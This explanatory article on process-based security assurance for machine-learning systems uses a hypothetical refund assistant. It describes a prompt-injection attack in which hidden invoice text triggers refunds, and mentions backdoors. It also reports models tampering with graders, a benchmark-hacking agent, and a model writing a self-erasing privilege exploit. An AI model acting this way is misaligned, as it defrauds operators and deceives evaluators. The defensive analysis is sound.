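# Process-based assurance for machine-learning security: which practices reduce failures, and how we know

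## Assurance activities, artifacts and the machine-learning lifecycle

Process-based assurance means judging the security of a machine-learning system by the work people did on it, including how they vetted the training data, whether anyone analysed the design for weaknesses, who attacked the finished product and what they found, and how the organisation controls what goes into a release. A scanning tool's result or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is not treated as sufficient proof. The approach comes from conventional software, where security became a subject of its own around 2001. The first books and university classes on it appeared that year, according to the consultant Gary McGraw in *Software Security* (2004).

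Process-based assurance is attractive partly because nobody has a good direct measurement of security. Fortune (2026) reported that the field has not agreed on what it would mean to measure whether an AI system is secure, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) recommends good assurance processes partly for that reason. Whether such processes prevent break-ins is a separate empirical question. Some activities, applied to some parts of a system, may substantially reduce security failures, while others may do little beyond adding paperwork.

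### The basic terms

A hypothetical mail-order company has built a customer-service assistant. The company downloaded another firm's published language model and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower body of text) on several years of its own support tickets. The assistant reads documents that customers upload and can issue refunds. Before it goes live, the managers want to know whether it is secure.

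The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions of assurance. A recurring one, adapted from a 2019 international standard, is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A note adds that this confidence applies to specific claims and rests on credible evidence. For a system, assurance therefore means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property such as security.

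The property has to be stated fairly narrowly. NIST's glossary entry for *system assurance* includes freedom from exploitable vulnerabilities, whether accidental or deliberate, introduced at any point in the system's life. Probably nobody could show that for a large program, let alone a language model. The company has some hope of supporting a narrower claim, such as "No customer can obtain a refund on someone else's order."

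*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides an assurance case into three elements: the claim, the evidence (what people have observed of the system), and an argument for why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. Without the argument, a large collection of test results can look like assurance even though nobody has examined whether it supports the claim.

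A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause a security failure, whether or not anyone has. A security failure is an event in which an attacker, or a system acting outside its authority, violates confidentiality (someone sees data they should not), integrity (data or actions become wrong) or availability (the service stops). If the assistant exceeds the authority the company gave it and refunds four hundred people who never asked, that is a security failure even though no attacker was involved.

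Software engineers usually divide vulnerabilities into implementation bugs and design flaws. A bug is a local mistake in the code, such as a missing check on the length of an input. A flaw is a systemic problem that only redesign can correct, such as an error-handling routine that leaves the system insecure whenever an error occurs. *Engineering Security Vulnerability Prevention, Detection, and Response* (Williams, McGraw and Migues, 2018) repeats the widely held view that the two are equally common, but takes it from an earlier book by McGraw and offers no count of its own.

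An assurance activity is work that people do to find, prevent or rule out security problems, such as a design review. An artifact is anything people can examine that is produced or used in building or running the system, such as a data set, a model file, a configuration or the running system itself.

Assurance activities produce two kinds of evidence. Process evidence concerns how people built and checked a system. An example is a company's signed record that two engineers went through its support tickets and removed the card numbers before fine-tuning. Product evidence comes from examining or testing the system itself, such as a tester's report on a week spent trying to extract card numbers from the finished assistant.

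Both kinds of evidence have obvious gaps. The signed record shows that the engineers did the work, but they may still have missed a hundred numbers. The test result applies only to one version of the assistant, at the points the tester probed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues more generally that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that test conditions match operational conditions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) found few resources that address both the process of building an AI system and the outcomes it produces.

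### The lifecycle and what each stage leaves behind

To ask which activity works on which artifact, we need a list of artifacts. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) provides the standard list for machine learning. It divides the work into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and names the inputs and outputs of each stage. Teams repeat the stages, because when a model fails its checks they go back to the data or the training.

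Data management starts from the requirements that the model must satisfy. People collect samples, clean and label them, create more where there are too few, and analyse the result for gaps. The stage produces a training set and a separate verification set, which an independent team can use to check the model later.

An attacker can exploit reused data by planting malicious entries in it. These can create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave as the attacker chose on particular inputs. This is one form of data poisoning, the planting or altering of training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Ashmore and colleagues listed the detection of such backdoors as an open problem, so they recommended controlling the process instead, by obtaining data from trustworthy sources and protecting it from tampering in transit.

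In model learning, engineers choose a type of model, set the training parameters and train the model. The outputs are a trained model and what the survey calls a performance deficit report, which shows the people in charge of the data where the model falls short. Engineers often start from an existing model, as the mail-order company did. This saves a lot, but the old model's faults can carry over, and Ashmore and colleagues listed ensuring that existing models are free of faults as an unsolved problem. McGraw (2022), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, lists a compromised base model among his top five machine-learning risks.

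Model verification produces a verified model and a verification result. The result should give a prospective user enough information to decide whether the model suits the intended job. The team turns the requirements into tests, runs them against the verification set and, where mathematically possible, proves that certain properties hold.

The survey's notation for data shows why security is awkward here. Let *I* be the set of all inputs that the model can accept. It contains the subsets *O*, the inputs expected in normal operation; *F*, the inputs that arrive when another part of the system has failed; and *A*, the inputs that arrive during an attack. For a camera on a car, *O* includes images taken with a fly on the lens, *F* includes images taken through a cracked lens, and *A* includes images that someone has altered slightly so that the model misreads them.

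Normal testing concentrates on *O*, but a security claim depends heavily on *A*. Testers can try the known attacks in *A*, but they have no list of the unknown ones. For the assistant, *I* is roughly any text short enough to fit, and *A* is whatever a thief might think of typing. Testers also cannot rely on the usual measure for conventional software, the share of the code that the tests exercised, because running every line of a neural network's code shows almost nothing about what the trained network will do.

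Deployment involves integrating the verified model with ordinary software, then monitoring and updating it. The artifact is the running system, which can collect data for the next round of data management.

The scheme addresses safety in settings such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and Ashmore and colleagues (2021) use "assurance" only for evidence that supports safety arguments. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, object that the survey leaves out secure development practice. The list of artifacts applies easily to security, but a team cannot assume that checks against accidents will also stop an intelligent attacker.

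Of the 52 papers on threats in Chen and Babar's review, 30 concerned attacks on models, 15 attacks on data and only 7 attacks on the wider system, where the assistant's refunds happen.

### Artifacts that language models add

The 2019 survey was written with components such as road-sign classifiers in mind, which take an image and output a label. A language-model assistant has several more artifacts. Changing any of them can alter what the system does, and most are easy to edit after the model has been verified.

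The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The assistant's might run to two pages on tone, refund policy and forbidden topics. It is plain text, and someone in marketing may be able to change it at short notice.

Tool permissions determine which outside functions the model can call and within what limits. For the refund tool, a configuration file sets whether it accepts any order number or only the current customer's, and whether refunds are limited to a fixed sum. Testing the model on its own cannot reveal these settings.

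A retrieval store is a collection of documents that software searches for relevant passages to add to the model's input. The company's store might hold product manuals, past correspondence and customer uploads. Some of that text comes from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

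The environments in which developers train and evaluate models belong on the list as much as the model does. For a system that can act, these include working files, accounts, network connections and a scoring program. If an evaluation environment has a live connection to the payment system, a test can cause a real loss. A loophole in the scoring program can reward the wrong behaviour in training or give a model an undeserved good score.

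### Where the pairing of activities with artifacts comes from

Matching particular reviews to particular artifacts goes back to McGraw's software security "touchpoints". In a 2004 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, McGraw, then chief technology officer of the consultancy Cigital, went through the artifacts that a software project produces and matched each with a practice.

During requirements, the team writes abuse cases, which describe how the system should behave under attack and specify what needs protection, from whom and for how long. During design, analysts carry out a risk analysis by writing down the assumptions, identifying possible attacks and ranking what they find. Reviewers then check the source code with tools that scan for common mistakes. Once the system is running, penetration testers try to break in, and operations staff then watch for real attacks and tell the developers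 what they learn.

McGraw restated the scheme for programmers in Dr. Dobb's, a trade magazine, this time as seven touchpoints numbered "according to effectiveness and importance":

1. code review
2. risk analysis of the architecture
3. penetration testing
4. security testing based on known attack patterns
5. abuse cases
6. security requirements
7. monitoring in operation

He added an eighth as a bonus, analysis by people outside the design team. He said he tied everything to artifacts because companies defend their own ways of building software almost religiously, and a scheme that refers only to artifacts can avoid that dispute.

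The ranking is somewhat suspect because the article offers no measurements to support it, and McGraw sat on the technical advisory board of Fortify Software, which sold a tool for the top-ranked activity. He argues for starting with code because, as he puts it in the O'Reilly book chapter *Code Review with a Tool*, source code is the one artifact that every software project has. That argument makes no claim about effectiveness. He also cautions that passing an easy penetration test reveals very little, although failing one means deep trouble.

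The argument for code, made above for conventional software, is weaker in machine learning. In his 2022 talk, McGraw observes that a conventional program spells out how to do a task, whereas machine-learning developers specify what they want and leave the how to training. Much of the behaviour therefore comes from the data. McGraw also presented a risk analysis by the Berryville Institute, which he co-founded, that lists 78 risks for a generic machine-learning system. Of these, 28 concern raw data, the assembly of data sets or the finished data sets, and 11 concern the learning algorithm. These are counts of risks that analysts thought of, and they do not measure how often each risk leads to harm. They do suggest that a team that reviews only its code leaves a large part of the system unexamined.

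Assurance activities can still be paired with artifacts in machine learning. Data sets and downloaded models need a provenance check, which requires a verifiable record of where an artifact came from and what people did to it. For the running system, the nearest counterpart to penetration testing is red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would.

### The refund assistant's artifacts

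The table lists the artifacts the mail-order company would have to examine and one way each could fail. The failures are invented, and none requires an unusually skilled attacker.

| Artifact | One way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Requirements | They never mention refunds to a card other than the one that paid, so nobody builds a check. |
| Design | The payment system trusts every request that comes from the assistant. |
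| Support tickets for fine-tuning | An attacker files tickets that teach the model to link a certain phrase with an approved refund. |
| Verification set | The team drew it from the same tickets, so the planted phrase looks like correct behaviour. |
| Downloaded model | It contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. |
| Fine-tuned model | It repeats a customer's home address from an old ticket. |
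| Verification result | It describes last month's model, which the company has since replaced. |
| Connecting code | A bug skips the refund limit when the amount is in a foreign currency. |
| System prompt | It includes a password, and a patient customer talks the assistant into revealing it. |
| Tool permissions | The refund function accepts any order number, including other people's. |
| Retrieval store | One customer's uploaded contract turns up in an answer to another. |
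| Evaluation environment | It holds live payment credentials, so practice refunds pay out real money. |
| Running system and its logs | Nobody gets an alert when refunds jump tenfold over a weekend. |

A single theft can involve several rows of the table. For example, a customer could upload an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund the last ten orders in full. The document reader passes the hidden instruction to the model, the model follows it, the refund function accepts other customers' order numbers, and the payment system issues the refunds because the request came from the assistant.

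An investigator could reasonably locate the vulnerability in the model, the permissions or the design, and that choice affects which missing activity they blame. Red teaming the running assistant might have shown that the model followed hidden text. A review of the permissions would have found the unrestricted order numbers, and a risk analysis of the design could have caught the payment system's misplaced trust before training began.

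## The case for assuring the process and not relying on tools alone

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) argues in *No Security Meter for AI* that no existing tool measures how secure an AI system is. The mail-order company's managers could buy the model with the best score on published security benchmarks, which would be quicker than reviewing thirteen artifacts, but on BIML's view the score would not show them how secure the model is.

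BIML is a donor-funded research group, and McGraw wrote the paper with Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett. In its press release, BIML (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998. Practitioners then concentrated on penetration testing and buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. According to BIML, most practitioners in 2026 are still talking about red teaming and prompt injection. Schneier (2026) reposted the executive summary in *On AI Security* and called the paper a good report, but added no argument of his own.

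The press release and executive summary do not number the premises, but the argument seems to need five:

1. Security belongs to a whole system in use, so no single score captures it.
2. A test can show that a system has weaknesses, but it cannot show that none remain.
3. Models can do well on published benchmarks because they saw the answers in training or because they exploited the scoring.
4. Software became more secure when companies moved from penetration testing to measured practices.
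5. Machine learning is enough like software for the same move to work again.

The claims about scores and tests, if true, are reasons not to trust a meter, but they give no reason to think that process works any better. BIML's case for process depends on the claims about software's history and software's resemblance to machine learning.

### A property of the whole system

The executive summary describes security as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how a system's parts work together and no part has it alone. Suppose two shops download the same model. One lets the model refund only the current customer's order, up to fifty dollars, while the other lets it refund any order in full. The model has the same benchmark score in both shops, but a thief can steal far more from the second.

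The publisher of a model cannot know who will download it. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) argues that general-purpose models have no well-defined operational boundaries, meaning limits on where and for what purpose people will use them, which makes their risks hard to assess. Engineers who design a brake controller can list the conditions it will meet, but a language model might be used to answer questions about kettles or to read hospital records.

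McMahon adds that being good at security tasks and being secure are completely different problems. A model could find vulnerabilities in other people's code very well and still reveal the password in its own system prompt to a customer who keeps asking. A buyer who chooses the model with the best hacking score may therefore be using the wrong measure.

Complexity alone does not rule out a useful overall rating. Cars are complicated systems too, and buyers find crash-test star ratings useful. One reason these ratings work is that a concrete barrier does not adapt to a car's weaknesses, as an attacker would. The premise rules out only a single number that covers everything, which leaves room for narrow measurements, such as the share of 500 malicious invoices that get this particular assistant to issue a refund when it has its real permissions. The managers should want that number, as long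 as they do not treat it as a security rating.

### What a passed test leaves open

McGraw calls penetration testing a "badness-ometer" to warn that a pass reveals very little. The best possible reading is "who knows?", and no reading means "secure". In the press release, he says that benchmark scores for AI security are even worse.

The scale stops where it does for a statistical reason. Suppose testers draw *n* malicious messages at random from a huge collection, and the assistant resists all of them. If each message has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at least 5% only when *p* is no more than about 3/*n*. After 10,000 messages without a failure, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 successes per million messages.

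This is the favourable case, because real attackers do not draw at random from the testers' collection. A thief who finds one wording that works can send it repeatedly, with a success rate that may be close to 100%.

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If a tester gets even one refund on a stranger's order, that refutes the claim that no customer can do so.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, drew out a consequence of this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come. This makes a claim of the form "you are insecure unless you do X" impossible to refute, since a sceptic would have to find a system that omits X and show that it is secure. By contrast, a single break-in at a company that does X would refute the claim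 that X is sufficient for security.

Herley concluded that defensive measures tend to accumulate, because a newly discovered attack can justify adding a measure but no possible observation can justify removing one. Claims that a measure is necessary also provide no systematic way to rank measures by importance, so people compare their assumptions instead.

This argument helps BIML against a vendor who insists that every company needs the vendor's scanner, but it applies equally to people who sell or recommend processes. In the press release, Phil Venables, a partner at Ballistic Ventures (a BIML benefactor), says that security has to be "built in, not bolted on". Taken literally, this means that any system with bolted-on security is insecure.

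Advocates of design reviews can explain away any outcome that seems to count against the reviews. If a company skips the design review, adds a filter just before launch and then goes five years without a known breach, an advocate can say that no serious attacker has tried yet, or that the company failed to notice a breach. If a company with a full programme of reviews is breached, the advocate can say that the reviewers did a poor job.

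Advocates can make their case testable by predicting something countable instead of claiming that companies are "insecure". They might predict that, among 200 similar companies, those that review their designs will suffer fewer breaches over the next two years. This claim is less impressive and would take a lot of work to check, but the breach counts could show that it is wrong.

### Benchmarks that an agent can pass without doing the task

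BIML's paper compares today's security benchmarks to "Halloween costumes in a security theater". Beyond the general limits of testing, BIML argues that publishing a benchmark contaminates it, because models can learn the questions and answers in training, and that benchmarks measure narrow performance rather than actual capability.

BIML cites a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in support. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the study, which PhD student Hao Wang led with Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song. The team audited eight of the most influential benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. The researchers built an agent that ignored the tasks and attacked the harness, the software that runs a benchmark and scores the agent.

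The agent scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. The researchers attribute this more to a systemic failure of the harnesses to adequately isolate the agent from the machinery that graded it than to individual bugs in the scoring code.

BIML slightly overstates the result when it says that all eight benchmarks can be exploited for near-perfect scores, since 73% is not near-perfect. It also presents the study as confirming its complaint about contamination, but that is a different fault, because an agent that breaks into the harness does not need to have seen the answers. Buntz makes the same distinction.

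OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, provides better evidence of contamination. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the audit found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Buntz reports that it also found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems audited. That percentage probably exaggerates how common such flaws were in the whole set, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed.

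The Berkeley agent's builders designed it to cheat, but other models have cheated on their own. Buntz mentions that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tampering with graders in 2025. On certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function, this happened in 100% of runs. More recently, Anthropic documented a model that could not solve a task directly and wrote a self-erasing exploit to gain extra privileges. A vendor could therefore publish an inflated score without knowing that its model had cheated.

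Some benchmarks fail in simpler ways. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a NeurIPS conference presentation, reports that more than half of the benchmarks examined have implementation flaws and that 80% do not acknowledge weaknesses in their design and implementation. A blog post on the work, ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives the example of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. An agent that does nothing is marked correct on 38% of the airline tasks. Another benchmark, WebArena, relies partly on a language model as judge, and that model has made an error when checking whether 45 plus 8 equals 63.

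Agents that do nothing are a particular problem in security testing. A refund assistant that refuses every request will pass every test of whether a thief can get money out of it, so a useful test must also count how many honest customers got their refunds.

These findings show that several widely used benchmarks were badly built, but they don't show that a good one is impossible. The group that presented at NeurIPS has published a 43-item checklist for building better benchmarks, drawn from 17 existing ones, and a harness can prevent the agent from accessing the grader. The eight benchmarks in the Berkeley study also rank agents by task performance rather than security. A security benchmark with equally poor isolation would probably be just as easy to exploit, but that is an inference.

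BIML advises using benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks. This is odd advice if benchmarks are "fundamentally broken", because if a model can get full marks without doing the tasks, the ranking is unreliable too. Comparisons are reasonable when someone has checked how the models got their scores.

Wang blames the way people build benchmarks. He told Buntz that the old "waterfall" method of software development, in which a project goes through fixed stages in order, had an explicit stage for system design, and that many agent benchmarks skip it. This is a plausible argument for process, but it is one researcher's diagnosis after the fact, not based on a comparison of benchmarks built with and without a design stage.

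### How far machine learning resembles software

BIML calls the data from which a model learns what to do a "WHAT pile", in keeping with McGraw's contrast between "how" and "what". It argues that controlling the provenance and integrity of that data is the most concrete step organisations can take today. On this view, cleaning up a model's WHAT pile is roughly equivalent to reviewing a program's source code.

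The mail-order company can follow this advice for its own support tickets but can do very little about the downloaded model, because another firm assembled the training data and may never have shown it to anyone. The advice is most useful to the relatively few organisations that train large models from scratch.

Trail of Bits also thinks that applicable techniques already exist and only need adapting to machine learning. This expectation comes from people with long experience of software, and they could well be right. BIML is fairly cautious, answering "Probably" in its executive summary to the question of whether a move like the one in software security will work for AI.

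One reason for doubt is that a learned flaw cannot be repaired by changing a line of code. When a reviewer notices that the refund limit does not apply to foreign currencies, a developer adds the missing check and reruns the test, and anyone can read the repair. If a red team discovers that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in white text on an uploaded invoice, no engineer can point to the numerical settings responsible, because the behaviour comes from a vast number of them that training adjusted together.

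The engineers can train the model on invoices that contain instructions in white text until it ignores those instructions. They still cannot tell by inspection whether it has learned to ignore all instructions in documents or only those in white text. The extra training may also have changed how the model handles unrelated tasks, so the team has to repeat its earlier tests. Much of the value of reviewing software comes from fixing what reviewers find, and here the team cannot be sure that the fix worked.

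Another of Wang's papers, on a method called SecPI, gives some idea of how training can change the behaviour of models that write code. According to Buntz, adding generic security reminders to a model's instructions consistently made its code less likely to work correctly. Training the model to reason about security in a structured way made its code both more secure and more likely to work correctly. The researchers trained only on Python problems, but the gains carried over to C, C++, JavaScript and Go.

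This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a model through its data. It also means that the effects of training can spread well beyond the examples, and they may not always be welcome. The result is limited as evidence for BIML's case because the researchers measured the gains across languages with a benchmark, and because they measured the security of the code the model writes rather than the model's own resistance to attack.

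The analogy with software is also weak because a model can misbehave without there being a mistake for a reviewer to find. Faults in conventional software usually come from someone's mistake, and reviews work by catching mistakes. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. A model can also misbehave when the team has vetted the data, followed the training plan and signed every form.

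BIML's defenders can reply that much of an AI system is still ordinary software. The company may never stop its model from following instructions in white text, but a developer can change the refund function in an afternoon so that it rejects other customers' order numbers. Developers can read and test that change, and it lasts until someone edits it. So the analogy with ordinary software holds well for the permissions, the connecting code and the payment system, but much less well for the model. This is a good reason for the company to begin with the design, but it is not evidence that design reviews reduce losses.

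### Direct evidence about the product

Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and medical devices debated process evidence well before prompt injection became a concern. Many of their standards assign software a safety integrity level based on how much risk it must control, and prescribe more demanding development methods at higher levels. Under the international standard IEC 61508, the top level for a system in continuous use corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,000 years.

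In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid of the University of York objected that nobody had shown that the prescribed methods deliver the failure rates attached to the levels. A team could follow every method and still have no grounds for claiming the failure rate. He wanted safety arguments to rest on evidence about the software itself.

A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar view in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It wanted developers to state explicitly which properties they claim for a system and to back each claim with evidence that outsiders can examine. It considered a rigorous process necessary to keep that evidence trustworthy, but not a substitute for direct evidence about the product.

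Their objection applies at least as strongly to the refund assistant. A record that engineers reviewed the design is evidence about the assistant's security only if systems with reviewed designs tend to be more secure. That generalisation needs support for conventional software, and even more for machine learning. A test of the assistant does not depend on it. If the tester uploads a poisoned invoice and the assistant pays out no money, we have learned something about this assistant.

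Process evidence also goes stale without anyone noticing. If someone in marketing edits the system prompt after a review is signed, the review no longer describes the system in use, but the document looks the same. A company can game its process record too, much as an agent can game a benchmark. If customers or regulators judge it by the number of reviews it completes, it has an incentive to complete many quick ones, even though a longer record doesn't stop a thief from attacking the assistant.

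The first reply is that McDermid and the committee were writing about software that engineers can specify and read. For a language model, the better kinds of direct evidence, such as a mathematical proof that it will never approve a stranger's refund, are generally unavailable. That leaves testing, with all the gaps described above, so someone who also rejects process evidence has very little to go on. This is true, but needing process evidence does not make it any stronger.

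Test results are hard to interpret without knowing how people produced them. Nobody could tell from a pass alone that the verification set came from the same poisoned tickets as the training set. To find that out, an investigator has to ask about the process the team used to assemble it. Similarly, a Berkeley score of 100% looks like excellent product evidence to someone who does not know how the harness was built or what the agent did to it.

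Some faults may also be nearly impossible to find in the finished product. A tester could try phrases for years without finding the one that triggers a backdoor. Controlling the data, as Ashmore and colleagues recommended, at least gives an attacker fewer opportunities to plant one, though how many fewer should be measured.

BIML also supports examining the product. Another of its priorities is research on internal model observability, meaning ways to look inside a model rather than only probe it from outside. If that research succeeds, it will supply the kind of direct evidence that the safety engineers wanted. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give a record of activities in the meantime. It seems fair to weight that record roughly in proportion to the data linking those activities to fewer failures, and to insist on testing the product as well.

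### Whether measured practices made software more secure

According to BIML, software security moved from penetration testing to source code analysis, then to architectural risk analysis, and finally to process-based standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study of what organisations' software security programmes do.

This is a credible history of what security specialists spent their time on, and McGraw was there for most of it. But BIML's case depends on a stronger empirical claim, that software had fewer security failures because of the change. A list of successive practices cannot establish that, because a profession can replace one ineffective practice with another, as doctors once did with different forms of bloodletting.

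The BSIMM also cannot establish that a practice reduces failures. McGraw, who co-authored the first edition in 2009, says in *BSIMM* that it is not a "how to" guide and describes it as a reflection of software security. If most companies in the study did something useless, the BSIMM would accurately report that most of them did it. McGraw also has a personal investment in this history because he helped create several of its practices, although BIML says it has no commercial stake in the AI systems it evaluates.

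To support the claim, someone would need to choose an outcome measure, such as breaches per company per year, show that it improved where companies adopted the practices, and rule out the many other explanations. Since 1998, software makers have introduced automatic updates, programmers have moved much of their work to languages that largely prevent buffer overflows, and operating systems have become better at containing a program that an attacker has taken over. Any of these changes might have reduced failures even at companies that did no design reviews.

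BIML advises starting work on process by identifying which assurance activities, applied to which machine-learning artifacts, reliably reduce risk, which more or less concedes that this has yet to be done. Even the descriptive stage seems to be incomplete for AI, since McGraw and Venables discussed when an AI version of the BSIMM might appear on an episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast. The mail-order company could learn from such a study how many other firms vet their training data, but the study would also need outcome data to show whether those firms lose less money to thieves.

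## What it takes to show that a practice prevents security failures

Suppose the mail-order company reviews the design of its refund assistant before launch, and no thief gets any money out of the assistant in the following year. The review prevented theft only if thieves would have got some money otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the review, so researchers estimate it, usually from similar companies that did no review or from the same company at an earlier date. Whether the result means anything depends on how good that estimate is and on what the researchers count.

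### What to count

Herley argued that no observation can show that a system is secure. If that is right, researchers have to count something else, and all the usual measures are incomplete.

| Outcome measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found before release | Weaknesses the team caught in time | Weaknesses nobody found. A high count can mean a bad product or a good search. |
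| Vulnerabilities reported after release | Weaknesses that got past the team | Weaknesses in products that nobody examines |
| Time to repair | Speed of response once the team knows | The months or years before anyone knew |
| Success rate of a fixed attack | How often a set of attacks works on one version | Every attack outside the set |
| Breaches | Actual security failures | Failures that nobody noticed or admitted |
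| Insurance claims | Failures that cost an insured company money | Uninsured companies and losses too small to claim |

Vulnerabilities are convenient to study because they are plentiful, but most do no harm. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures in real organisations, cites an estimate that only about 5% are ever exploited. A practice could remove half of a product's vulnerabilities without preventing any break-ins if no attacker would have used that half.

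Breach counts depend heavily on how a breach is defined. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, analysed an official survey that asked Israeli firms whether they had "to handle" any attack in the past 12 months. The question covered attempts as well as successful break-ins. Of the 993 firms in the analysis, 46% answered yes, but only about a tenth of those reported any harm. A precaution that stopped every attacker at the last moment might not have changed the 46% figure.

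Insurance claims always involve a tangible loss, which is their great advantage. Even so, insurers sometimes resolve an incident without a formal claim.

The success rate of a fixed attack looks like the best-controlled measure, since a tester can upload the same 500 malicious invoices before and after a change. But someone has to decide which attacks succeeded, and with language models the judge is often another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this matters. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected measured rate is then

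TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A team could therefore appear to have made its model safer when it had only changed the style of the model's answers, and with it the judge's error rates.

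An attack's reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99^392). Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that took the best of 392 responses for one attack method and a single response for the other. The reported success rates of 89% and 31% are therefore weak evidence that the first method is better.

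### When the safer team looks worse

Two hypothetical teams build similar products that would each ordinarily contain 100 latent flaws (flaws that exist whether or not anyone has found them). Team A adopts a practice that cuts the number to 60 and makes the remaining flaws easier to notice, so people find and report half of them. Team B changes nothing, and people find a fifth of its flaws.

| | Team A | Team B |
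|---|---|---|
| Latent flaws | 60 | 100 |
| Share found | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Reported flaws | 30 | 20 |
| Flaws nobody has found | 30 | 80 |

Suppose Team A adopts a practice that removes 40% of the flaws in its product but also makes the share of flaws that are found and reported 2.5 times as large. Team A will then have 50% more reported flaws than an otherwise identical team without the practice, although its product is much safer. This distortion is called detection bias. In this example, the practice will look beneficial only if it increases the share found by a factor of less than about 1.67. The studies of npm and PyPI, the public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, face this problem whenever they use reported vulnerabilities as the outcome.

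OpenSSL is a free cryptographic library that many websites use to secure connections. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL that let attackers obtain private keys and passwords remotely, became public in April 2014. The project then made code review compulsory, resumed automated scans of its code and adopted fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed inputs. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) found that reported vulnerabilities rose from 4 per year before Heartbleed to about 30 per year in 2014–2016.

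Only 5 of the 91 vulnerabilities reported in those three years were in code written after Heartbleed. People were mostly finding old mistakes, so the high count doesn't show that the new practices failed. Reports then fell to 7.3 a year in 2017–2019, close to the average of 7.0 for the four years before Heartbleed, though the later vulnerabilities were less severe.

Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security. This seems right, at least where the amount of scrutiny has changed. He also suggests that a certificate of good development practice may be a better indicator. That claim is harder to establish from one project that gained the certificate, new funding and many more contributors in the same two years.

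Breach surveys have the same weakness. An earlier version of the Israeli study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), warns that firms investing little in security may not know they were attacked. These unnoticed attacks make precautions look less useful than they are.

### Why careful companies can have more breaches

A confounder is a factor that affects both the practice and the outcome, such as company size. Suppose that design reviews halve the yearly risk of a breach, from 20% to 10% at large companies and from 4% to 2% at small ones. Suppose also that 900 of 1,000 large companies do reviews, compared with 100 of 1,000 small ones.

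The 1,000 companies that do reviews have 90 + 2 = 92 breaches, and the 1,000 that skip them have 20 + 36 = 56. A researcher who ignored company size would therefore conclude that reviews raise the risk of a breach by nearly two-thirds.

Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* that studies using simple statistics can link higher security spending or installing updates with higher rates of compromise. When researchers account for how many attackers a company faces and how exposed it is, they find that good security does matter.

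Confounding can also make a practice look more effective than it is. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes data on organisations hit by ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Among victims that used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), 69% paid, compared with 81% of the others. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked files, so a likelier explanation is that organisations that use it are better at security in general, including at recovering from an attack.

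Reverse causation means that the outcome led to the practice. Firms often add precautions after a break-in, so a survey taken at one moment may find the most precautions at the firms that have had the most incidents. In the Israeli data, an ordinary regression linked each extra precaution with a 2.3-percentage-point *higher* chance of an incident.

Gandal and colleagues tried to address this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with its incidents. Their instrument was whether the firm said it had fully implemented a government security guide issued in 2017, well before the period the survey covered. Firms that said they had took an average of 15.8 precautions, compared with 14.7 for the rest. Of these firms, 42% reported an incident, compared with 49% of the others. Dividing the 7-percentage-point difference in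 incidents by the 1.1 extra precautions gives a fall of roughly 6 percentage points per precaution.

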